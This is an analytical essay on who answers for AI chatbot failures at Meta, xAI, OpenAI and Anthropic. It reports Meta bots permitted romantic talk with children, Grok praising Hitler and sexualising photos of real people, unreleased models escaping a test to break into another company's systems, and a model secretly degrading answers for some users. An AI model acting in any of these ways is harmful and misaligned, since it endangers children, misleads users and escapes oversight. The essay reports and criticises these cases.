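In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. One entry allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025), which carried the Reuters article. Another allowed a chatbot to praise a child's looks, with sample wording for a shirtless eight-year-old. But the standards barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

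Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the document. This sign-off was broader than the one OpenAI described for the flattering ChatGPT update, but it may have made it easier for each department to assume that another had considered the effect on children. Reuters did not report that Zuckerberg had approved or seen the document.

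Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, confirmed that the document was genuine. He called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them. It did so after Reuters asked about them. He said Meta's policies already banned sexualised role play between adults and minors, but conceded that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Another representative described the passages as hypotheticals and not actual policy, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

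"Error" is a poor explanation for what the drafters of the standards did, because someone had to think up examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies and choose an age cutoff. It is a better explanation for the approval, since a lawyer who signs off on 200 pages may never have read the entry on children. The document warned that it did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies, so the entry shows what Meta would tolerate rather than what it wanted, but setting that limit is the purpose of a content rule.

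Markey, a US senator who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, wrote to the company that the mistake was "inexplicable". He also pointed out that Meta's standards kept giving examples about children, even though Meta says children may not use its platforms.

Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters raised, so the company presumably stood by them as policy. One passage made an exception to the ban on hate speech that let the assistant write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Another let it invent a false story about a living public figure, as long as it added that the story was untrue. Meta declined to share the updated document, so outsiders can't check what replaced the entry on children.

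Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform that lets a user post troubling material differs from one that produces the material itself. The difference also matters for responsibility inside the company, because when Meta AI writes something troubling that the standards allow, Meta's staff decided in advance that it could, whereas a Facebook post is written by a user.

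### What employees wrote about Zuckerberg

Documents from a lawsuit give a better view of what Zuckerberg wanted. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for failing to protect children from sexual predators, and he initially sued Zuckerberg as well, as Insurance Journal's *New Mexico Sues Meta, CEO Zuckerberg Over Child Protection Failures* (2023) reported. His office obtained internal emails and messages through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant records. They became public on January 26, 2026. The ones about chatbots come from early 2024, when Meta was releasing AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they might to a friend or partner. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described the main ones:

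- In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults have romantic chatbots that played characters under 18. He did not think it "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them.
- In February an employee, whose name the filing conceals, passed on Zuckerberg's views. He thought Meta should block sexually "explicit" conversations for at least younger teenagers, and should stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance.
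- The summary of a meeting on February 20 recorded that Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship", and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex".
- In March two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One said that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The same exchange mentioned romantic chatbots that users under 18 would be able to use.

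Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also warned in an email that sexual interactions could become the main thing teenagers did with the companions, and asked whether Meta really wanted to be known for that.

Torrez argued in the filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone accused Torrez of cherry-picking and said even the documents he had selected showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have explicit chatbots and that adults should not create under-18 characters for romance.

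Stone has a point about those characters, because Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with Sinha and Davis. The accusation that Zuckerberg overruled his safety staff therefore does not apply to everything they wanted. It fits parental controls much better, and Stone's quoted reply does not address those.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the filing cites, and some are further removed from him than others. The meeting summary is probably the best evidence because someone wrote it at the time for colleagues to act on, although a summary can lose the nuance of what a person said. "Mark decision" is much weaker evidence because it is one employee's report of what other managers said Zuckerberg had decided, and managers who wanted to end an argument had an obvious reason to use his name. Murati faced a similar problem when Altman told her what the lawyers thought, and she solved it by asking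 the lawyer. The reports do not cover whether anyone on Meta's safety staff asked Zuckerberg.

A decision about parental controls also differs from one about a clause in a rulebook. Whether parents can switch off a chatbot is a yes-or-no question that takes a minute to explain, so Zuckerberg would have understood it if it reached him.

Meta's leaders also had a public warning. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with minors, and that Zuckerberg had wanted looser guardrails. Meta denied that it had neglected protections for teenagers. Even if no one had noticed the entry on romantic talk with children in 2024, the report gave Meta strong reason to check its own rules. The entry stayed in the standards until Reuters asked about it in August.

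Meta announced parental controls for AI characters in October 2025. In January 2026, the week before the documents became public, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until the controls were ready. Engadget observed that these were the controls Zuckerberg had allegedly rejected.

### The outcome in New Mexico

The case went to trial in February 2026 and mostly concerned Facebook and Instagram. But according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots broke content policies up to 67% of the time. Meta had reportedly not released the product it was testing, so the figure shows that the company knew such failures were possible but doesn't measure how often users encountered them.

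The jurors also saw evidence about Zuckerberg's earlier decision, in 2019, to encrypt Facebook Messenger by default, which would prevent Meta from reading the messages. Fortune (2026) reported that employees had calculated the effect on Meta's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material. The calculation does not make the decision wrong, since encryption has real privacy benefits, but it shows that Meta staff sometimes estimate the harm a chief executive's decision might do. Nobody seems to have made such an estimate for the companions.

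In March the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, $375 million in all. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the rest of the case without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares). He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people.

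New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) covers chatbots only briefly, but the discussion is relevant to whether ignorance is an excuse. Meta spent much of the trial explaining that teenagers constantly get around its age checks, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as instructed either. Judge Biedscheid held that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". This is close to Thompson's view that not knowing about a particular failure is no excuse when failures of that kind were probable.

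Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate such a conversation with a minor. The second requirement is roughly what Sinha had asked for, and what Zuckerberg had reportedly agreed to, two and a half years earlier.

The judgment names only Meta as a defendant and makes no finding about what Zuckerberg knew or decided, so it does not settle whether Torrez or Stone read the 2024 messages correctly. Its practical force is also limited for now. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the changes and has said it will appeal. Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor, finding the proposed task too vague, and told Meta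 to report on its own compliance twice a year. The two payments total $942 million, less than 2% of the profit of about $60 billion that the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports for Meta in 2025.

### Grok's instructions, February to July 2025

Grok answers people publicly on X, the social network that Musk also owns, so its failures are unusually visible. xAI or Musk publicly explained four of them.

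| Episode | Blamed by xAI or Musk | Control that was missing | Promise or remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump | A recently hired employee | A second person's approval of prompt changes | xAI removed the instruction |
| May 2025: talk of "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | An unnamed employee | A review that one person could not get around | Checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review |
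| July 2025: antisemitic posts | A faulty update, and users' posts | A test of the updated bot against extremist users | xAI removed the old code and apologised |
| January 2026: sexualised images of real people | Users, and "adversarial hacking" of prompts | A reliable block on undressing people in photographs | Quick repairs, and partial limits on image tools |

The first two episodes involved Grok's system prompt. In February users found that someone had told Grok to disregard sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said publicly that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk had not been involved.

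In the early hours of May 14, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. The term refers to a false claim that white South Africans are the victims of an extermination campaign. Newsday (2025) reported xAI's explanation that an employee had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against the company's policies and values. Reilly (2025) wrote that xAI blamed a "rogue employee". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

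xAI said the employee had "circumvented" its existing code review for prompt changes, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). If one person can get around a review in the middle of the night, though, it is closer to a custom than a control. xAI had also had a warning, because The Decoder (2025) pointed out that it had blamed an unauthorised change in February too. After the first episode, it would have been a simple matter to require two people to approve any change. xAI made that kind of promise only after the second. (Its frontier safety framework, like Meta's, is no help in finding out who approves a prompt.)

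xAI also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This was a useful step, and more than most of its competitors do, because anyone can now see what Grok has been told. But outsiders can read a bad instruction only once it is in use. They also can't see who asked for it. Around the same time, Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll, and xAI had not clarified whether the May 14 change was the cause, The Decoder reported.

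The July episode was worse, and xAI did not blame a rogue employee for it. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI said that an update to the code around Grok, not the underlying model, had unexpectedly restored old instructions for about 16 hours. The instructions encouraged Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, and they made it too ready to echo extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with its users.

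By this account, the instructions returned by accident, but someone at xAI had deliberately written them for Grok to follow. The checks promised in May were meant to stop one employee from slipping in a change the company did not want, so they would not have caught instructions the company had once wanted.

### The images of January 2026

Around the new year, users on X began asking Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Copyleaks, an AI-detection company, estimated roughly one image a minute, while a separate sample from January 5 and 6 found 6,700 an hour, according to *Musk denies awareness of Grok sexual underage images*. The second figure is more than a hundred times the first, so the two must have counted different things or covered very different moments. Either rate would have been hard to miss on a network that Musk uses constantly.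 Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world were complaining by January 6.

In a January 14 post quoted in Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* (2026), Musk responded that he was not aware of any "naked underage images generated by Grok," adding, "Literally zero." He said Grok made images only when users asked for them and would refuse to produce anything illegal. He also said that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts led to something unexpected, xAI would fix the bug immediately.

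Musk's denial covers only naked images of children, which is much narrower than it sounds. It leaves out images of children in underwear or sexual poses and all images of adult women who never consented, which made up a large part of the complaints. *Musk claims Grok made “literally zero” naked child sex images* made much the same objection, that he wrote as if full nudity were the only problem. Musk did not say that anyone had searched for such images, although "literally zero" sounds like a count. A chief executive who has not looked can truthfully say he is aware of none. If he avoided looking so that he could say this, he would come close to what lawyers call wilful blindness, though the post alone cannot show that he did.

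His account of hacking also fits badly with how people made the pictures, which was mostly by asking Grok for them. X had by then stopped Grok from answering requests to undress people in its public replies, but paying subscribers could get around the restriction, and anyone else could press the "edit" button on an image. The separate Grok app and website had no new restrictions. Someone at X or xAI had to decide which of these to restrict first, and the partial restrictions look more like a product decision than a bug that engineers were still trying to fix.

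At this stage, regulators had mostly opened inquiries rather than found fault. Malaysia and Indonesia went further, imposing bans or taking legal action, according to Reuters' *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors*. A few hours after Musk's post, California's attorney general began investigating the "proliferation of nonconsensual sexually explicit material". That inquiry covers adults as well as children, so it could go badly for xAI even if Musk's statement about naked minors was entirely accurate.

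### Details and direction

The chief executive will not have seen every entry in a 200-page rulebook, but he influences the rules before they are written. When he calls a proposal too restrictive or turns down a safeguard, the people who write the detailed rules work within what he has said. He may have made a particular chatbot reply or clause much more likely without knowing about it.

The evidence that Zuckerberg set the direction at Meta is fairly strong. It includes a dated meeting summary and messages from several employees, and Meta's own defence is that he was "giving the direction" on explicit chatbots. The company disputes what he wanted but doesn't claim he left the matter to others.

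The entry about children is harder to trace to Zuckerberg's instructions. According to employees' records, he drew the line at "explicit" conversation. The standards allowed a chatbot to be romantic or sensual with a child, which falls just short of that line. One would expect this if the drafters were following his instructions and took "less restrictive than proposed" seriously. But the instruction about racier talk was for adults, and nothing in the reported messages connects the February meeting with the wording of the standards. The reports also don't say when Meta's staff wrote the entry, so it might predate the meeting. An earlier draft with a stricter rule, and a note explaining why someone had loosened it, would largely settle whether his instructions led to the entry.

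Clegg's email could matter more than any of this, because he predicted both the use and the backlash and was senior enough to write to Zuckerberg directly. The published accounts do not say who received the email, but if Zuckerberg did, he had a written warning from one of his most important executives.

There is plenty of public evidence about the direction Musk set for xAI, but much less about his part in particular decisions. When xAI introduced Grok in 2023, it advertised a chatbot that would answer "spicy" questions other AI systems reject, and it later gave the image generator a "spicy" mode. The company should have expected people to test the limits of that permissiveness. Condia's *I’m Not Aware* (2026) reports that Musk joked about the January scandal by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, and it calls the leadership's tone dismissive. The joke suggests that he knew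 what people were using Grok for, and it can't have encouraged xAI's staff to treat the problem as urgent. But it does not show that he had rejected a filter, or that anyone had proposed one to him.

Musk's role in the two prompt changes of early 2025 is even less clear. The first, in February, protected him from criticism. The second, in May, took up a subject on which Musk, who was born in South Africa, had posted many times. Babuschkin denied that Musk ordered the February change, and the only sign that he ordered the May one is the coincidence of subject. An employee could have acted without an order, guessing what Musk would like, which is unusually easy at xAI because Musk posts his opinions so often. That is speculation about a person xAI never named. The log of who changed the prompt on May 14, and any messages between that person and Musk, would show whether it is correct.

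## How OpenAI moved product and safety away from its chief executive, 2025–2026

Between May 2025 and July 2026, Sam Altman handed much of OpenAI to other people, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk tend to involve themselves directly in their companies' products. Fidji Simo and then Greg Brockman took over the ChatGPT business, and the head of safety, who had reported directly to Altman, ended up three levels below him. Altman announced the two biggest steps to staff himself, so the delegation was intentional, but it is much less clear what he still expected to hear about.

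### Products: Simo, then Brockman

On May 7, 2025, Altman told staff that Simo would become chief executive of applications and report to him, in a message OpenAI (2025) published the same day. Simo was then running Instacart, a grocery delivery company, and had been on OpenAI's board for a year. Altman's reason was that OpenAI had started as a research lab but was now also a product company and an infrastructure company, and each could be a large company of its own. At a dinner in August, shortly before Simo started work, he said it was an open question whether he could run one company, but "I certainly can't run four", according to The Verge's *The power shift inside OpenAI*.

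The Verge also described the probable reporting lines, though OpenAI had not settled all of them. Altman would keep Brockman, chief research officer Mark Chen, the chief scientist, the head of consumer hardware, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety. Simo would get the heads of operations, finance, product, software engineering, marketing, policy, legal and personnel. Lawyers and policy staff are among those most likely to object to a launch, and under this plan they would take their objections first to Simo, the executive in charge of the products, while Heidecke could go straight to Altman.

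Two-thirds of OpenAI reported up to Simo, according to Fortune (2026). Hinchliffe (2026) wrote that she ran nearly every aspect of the business while Altman handled research and compute (the chips and data centres that AI models run on).

Altman kept giving instructions to the product teams after this apparently clear delegation, which was written and dated. He had also told staff that he would "stay closely involved with key company decisions", without explaining which decisions were key or who would identify them for him. About four months after Simo started, he declared the "code red" over Google and told staff to make better use of user signals in ChatGPT. These instructions don't show what the product teams were reporting to him.

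In early April 2026 Simo began a medical leave that she expected to last "several weeks", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, and Brockman temporarily took over products. On May 15 OpenAI made his role official. It still expected Simo back and said she had worked with Brockman on the changes, according to a Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). On July 9 Simo announced that she would step down and become a part-time adviser, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). OpenAI did not plan to replace her, according to a CNBC report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*.

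The May reorganisation also moved Nick Turley from ChatGPT to products for businesses. He had overseen the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and had presumably learned more from it than any other manager. Ashley Alexander, who had joined from Instagram the previous summer to run health products, took over consumer products, according to The Decoder.

### Safety: from Altman to Chen

In late March 2026 Altman told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. He wanted to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information. He also announced that OpenAI had finished the initial development of its next major model, so much of the safety work on that model was presumably still to come. Ten months earlier, he had told staff that he would pay more attention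 to research, compute and Safety Systems.

Second-hand accounts disagree about who took over which team that day. By July, safety was under Chen. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical commentary published that month.

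| Date | Who ran products | Who ran safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Simo, under Altman | Heidecke, under Altman according to The Verge's early account |
| Late March 2026 | Simo, under Altman | Heidecke, after Altman gave up direct oversight |
| Early April 2026 | Brockman, standing in for Simo | Heidecke |
| May 15, 2026 | Brockman officially, though OpenAI still expected Simo back | Heidecke |
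| July 2026 | Brockman, who also took over sales strategy | Jain, under Glaese, who was under Chen |
| August 18, 2026 | Brockman | Jain, with a separate lead for each main type of severe risk |

The August entry comes from a dispute over the Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW repeated this in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without asking OpenAI, then added the company's denial. OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

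Both sides described much the same arrangement and disagreed mainly about whether to call it a team. But the change mattered for anyone trying to find out who was responsible for a decision. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job on AI that improves itself. TNW complained that no single team could now see all the risks together. According to OpenAI, Jain could see them together, and the Safety Advisory Group was still supposed to do so.

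As of early December 2026, OpenAI's statement appears to be the latest clear public account of the safety reporting line. The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". OpenAI may have given her the job permanently, or the spokesperson may just have shortened the title.

### The argument over merging safety with research

In his memo, Chen explained the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and had less time between releases, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Zeff that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

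The flattering update of April 2025 helps show why this is a good argument. The Model Behavior team objected to a finished model that had done well in tests. Someone worried about flattery who had seen how much weight the engineers were giving to users' ratings could have objected months earlier, when the recipe was easy to change. In favour of splitting up Preparedness, TNW made the related point that a central risk team can become the place where people file warnings and then forget them.

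The usual objection is that the person judging the risk now works for someone who wants the release. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported critics' view that a safety team inside research has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a product. Chen's reasons make this more worrying, because a shorter release cycle makes early safety involvement more useful but also makes each delay safety staff ask for more awkward for their boss.

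But Altman wanted releases too, probably more than anyone, so when Heidecke reported to him, the head of safety already worked for someone with a strong interest in launching. Critics have complained about both arrangements. In 2024 OpenAI moved the remaining members of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI much smarter than people, into its research division. Holmes wrote in The Information that critics had good reason to be sceptical, partly because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. Two years later, critics objected that safety sat under the head of research. I don't think these complaints contradict each other, because in both arrangements safety staff had a boss who stood to gain from a launch.

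A separate safety team may still lack resources, and a company can easily abolish it. OpenAI had promised its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but The New Yorker reported that the team got 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" first (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved superalignment that month, its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, and its seven-person mission alignment team in early 2026. Platformer revealed the last of these closures. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, testified at the Musk trial that other teams had taken on some of the superalignment and AGI Readiness research, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*.

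NASA's booster engineers were about as integrated as safety staff can be, and the review above them still failed. Chen's plan could well improve safety staff's analysis, but it also needs someone outside research who can see the raw results and has the power to act on them. The memo, as Zeff reported it, did not cover that.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports published with OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn after three and a half years at the company and called its culture "broken". In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing their faults "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson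 had worked there through several reorganisations. If he is right about the culture, reorganising the safety teams will not help much.

### What still reaches Altman

In August 2025, a concern that reached Heidecke needed only one more conversation to reach Altman. A year later, a concern from the lead for cybersecurity risks would have had to go through Jain, Glaese and Chen first. Any of them could reasonably settle it, shorten it or decide that someone was already dealing with it, and Altman would then hear a milder version or nothing.

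The merger also changed which disputes reach Altman. If Brockman wants to launch a product and Chen's safety staff object, Altman is still the lowest-ranking person with authority over both sides. But if researchers want to run a risky experiment and safety staff object, Glaese or Chen can now settle the dispute. Before March 2026, Altman was the lowest-ranking person with authority over both of those groups too. The change matters because research can do damage before OpenAI releases anything. In the Hugging Face incident that summer, unreleased models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.

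From the organisation chart, one would expect Altman still to hear about these things by default:

- anything that needs a lot of money or computing power, because he kept those jobs;
- a delay large enough to upset a major launch or the planned sale of shares to the public;
- a dispute that Brockman and Chen cannot settle between themselves;
- a failure that has become public.

Altman would probably not hear about a tester's doubts when a model passes its tests, or about a change to ChatGPT's tone that Alexander's team considers routine. This is an inference. OpenAI's internal rules may require staff to tell him more, and he can also ask. But the flattering update of April 2025 involved both testers' doubts and a change in tone.

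In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested stronger safeguards, and Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). A pause on that scale affects computing budgets and the next model's launch date, so he would have heard about it under almost any reporting structure. His knowledge of the pause is therefore little evidence of whether smaller concerns were reaching him.

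In July 2026 The Information listed eight directors, and Altman was the only OpenAI executive among them. If the other directors ask him about safety, his answer now depends on what Chen has told him. They can also use the board's safety committee or question staff themselves.

Staff could bypass the official reporting line, at least for a while. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models' reasoning readable with board members and top executives. They addressed the letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and wrote that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid and unsure of the rules. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information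 and denied punishing them over safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

They have an obvious interest in their own version. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who don't know what they may send, or to whom, will probably write only to their own managers, which makes the reporting line matter more. Reaching top executives isn't always enough, either. Two employees warned them about security months before the Hugging Face incident and were ignored, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

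### When a deputy leaves

A chief executive who delegates relies on the deputy's memory. Simo would have known which risks she had accepted, which complaints she had promised to look at again, and whose vague worries were worth taking seriously. Brockman could read whatever she had written down, but he would have had to work out the rest again himself. Altman may not have been able to help, because he had hired her so that he wouldn't have to follow such matters.

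OpenAI made past decisions harder to trace by moving several people at once. When Simo went on leave, Brockman took over products, while Jason Kwon, finance chief Sarah Friar and revenue chief Denise Dresser divided the rest of her work. At the same time, Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects under Altman, and Dresser also took on most of his work. Simo left in July. Lightcap and Dresser both announced their departures in one week in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). By that autumn, the executive responsible for commercial decisions made in February, her stand-in and the former chief operating officer had all left or were leaving.

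Some of the departures may have been good for the company. One source told Axios that they were a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*). But even a better executive starts without the previous one's knowledge.

It is especially hard to tell who decided what during the three months of Simo's leave. Brockman was at first only standing in for her, and a stand-in has some reason to leave difficult choices for the permanent boss. Simo was on medical leave, but OpenAI said she was helping to redesign the product organisation. If a sensitive product decision from those months turns out badly, each could sincerely believe that the other was responsible for it.

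After July, Brockman had day-to-day control of all four arms of the business while Altman concentrated on the company's direction and the share sale, according to *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. This arrangement is simpler because there is now one obvious person to ask about a product decision. But almost everything Altman officially hears about products also comes through Brockman, who is responsible for making those products succeed.

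## Anthropic's invisible restriction in Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released a model that gave some users deliberately weaker answers without telling them, then dropped the secrecy after about a day of protest. None of its published statements about the restriction names the person who decided on it, even though Anthropic's written rules name two people who sign its main risk assessments, which should make its decisions easier to trace than OpenAI's.

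### What happened to some requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on June 9. The company gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners because it is unusually good at hacking. To make the public version safe enough, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic promised in its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that "users will be informed whenever this occurs."

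A fourth restriction applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. Willison (2026) reproduced the original passage from the system card, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The methods Anthropic listed were changing the user's prompt, adding steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which alters a model's behaviour by training a small number of its weights or a small addition to them. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the passage also promised that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests", which is hard to reconcile with making the answers worse on purpose.

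Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, which suggests that a few customers would be heavily affected. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations each sent an average number of requests, about three in ten of their requests would get a weakened answer. The real share is probably lower, since companies that build AI models tend to be heavy users.

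### Whether Anthropic disclosed it

Anthropic disclosed the restriction on page 13 of the system card on the day of release, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* is therefore wrong that it "wasn't disclosed in the model's documentation". The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) no longer contains the passage, but a changelog entry dated June 11 confirms that an earlier version described the first safeguards. Engadget also wrote that Fable 5 quietly sent requests to a lesser model, but the original card ruled that out. Anthropic introduced the switch to another model later and made it visible.

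Anthropic therefore disclosed the restriction but concealed each use of it. A researcher who had read page 13 of the 319-page document knew that an answer might be deliberately poor, but could not tell whether a particular one was. Most users had presumably not read the document. The disclosure still mattered, because critics seem to have learned of the restriction from the document rather than by noticing weak answers.

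### The objections and the reversal

Anthropic said it was worried that Claude would speed up other developers' work on powerful systems, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service.

Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models and writes Interconnects, called the restriction "appalling". He argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI", and that Anthropic seemed to be protecting its lead in the name of safety. He asked why the company hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". He thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly, according to Goldman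 (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, which would widen its lead.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* was more sympathetic. It accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help competitors build frontier models, but called the secrecy a serious mistake. The distinction is sound, because a customer who gets a bad answer instead of a refusal may spend days looking for the fault in their own work, or publish a test of Fable 5 that measures the restriction as well as the model.

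Late on June 10 Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible, but did not remove it. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers using its programming interface would get a reason for a refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," the company said.

In a longer statement, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had kept the safeguard secret so that it could "ship quickly with very few false positives". It said a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand people trying different wordings until one gets through, while an invisible one can be aimed more narrowly.

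The technical point is sound, but Anthropic's quick reversal weakens it as an excuse. Within two days of the launch, the company announced a visible version, accepting that more harmless requests might trigger it. It could have made that choice before the launch. Users also couldn't report false positives they couldn't see, so the low error rate was based on Anthropic's own measurements.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson gave another reason for the restriction after the protest, which was that foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their chips. This may well have been part of Anthropic's thinking from the start, but the passage in the original card was about the pace of AI development and weak safeguards elsewhere.

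### Who decided

The best evidence is in the system card's section on model welfare. Anthropic's staff had built early prototypes of the invisible restriction, some of which made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly and produced what the company called apparent distress. Staff then monitored for this. They also gave Claude models internal documentation about the restriction and interviewed them about it. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's central concerns had been resolved by the launch.

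The restriction was planned, unlike the prompt change that xAI blamed on one employee. People working on the restriction and on model welfare knew about it before the launch and had documents describing it. Those documents may well show who approved it, but Anthropic has not published them.

The Responsible Scaling Officer probably knew too. Under Anthropic's process, this officer decides how a new model changes the company's latest risk assessment. The card's discussion of risk cites the restriction as a reason rival developers would be less likely to use Fable 5 for major research. According to the changelog, that discussion originally had a footnote on how the restricted model behaved. But Anthropic's policy does not cover whether users should know about a restriction, so the officer may not have considered that question.

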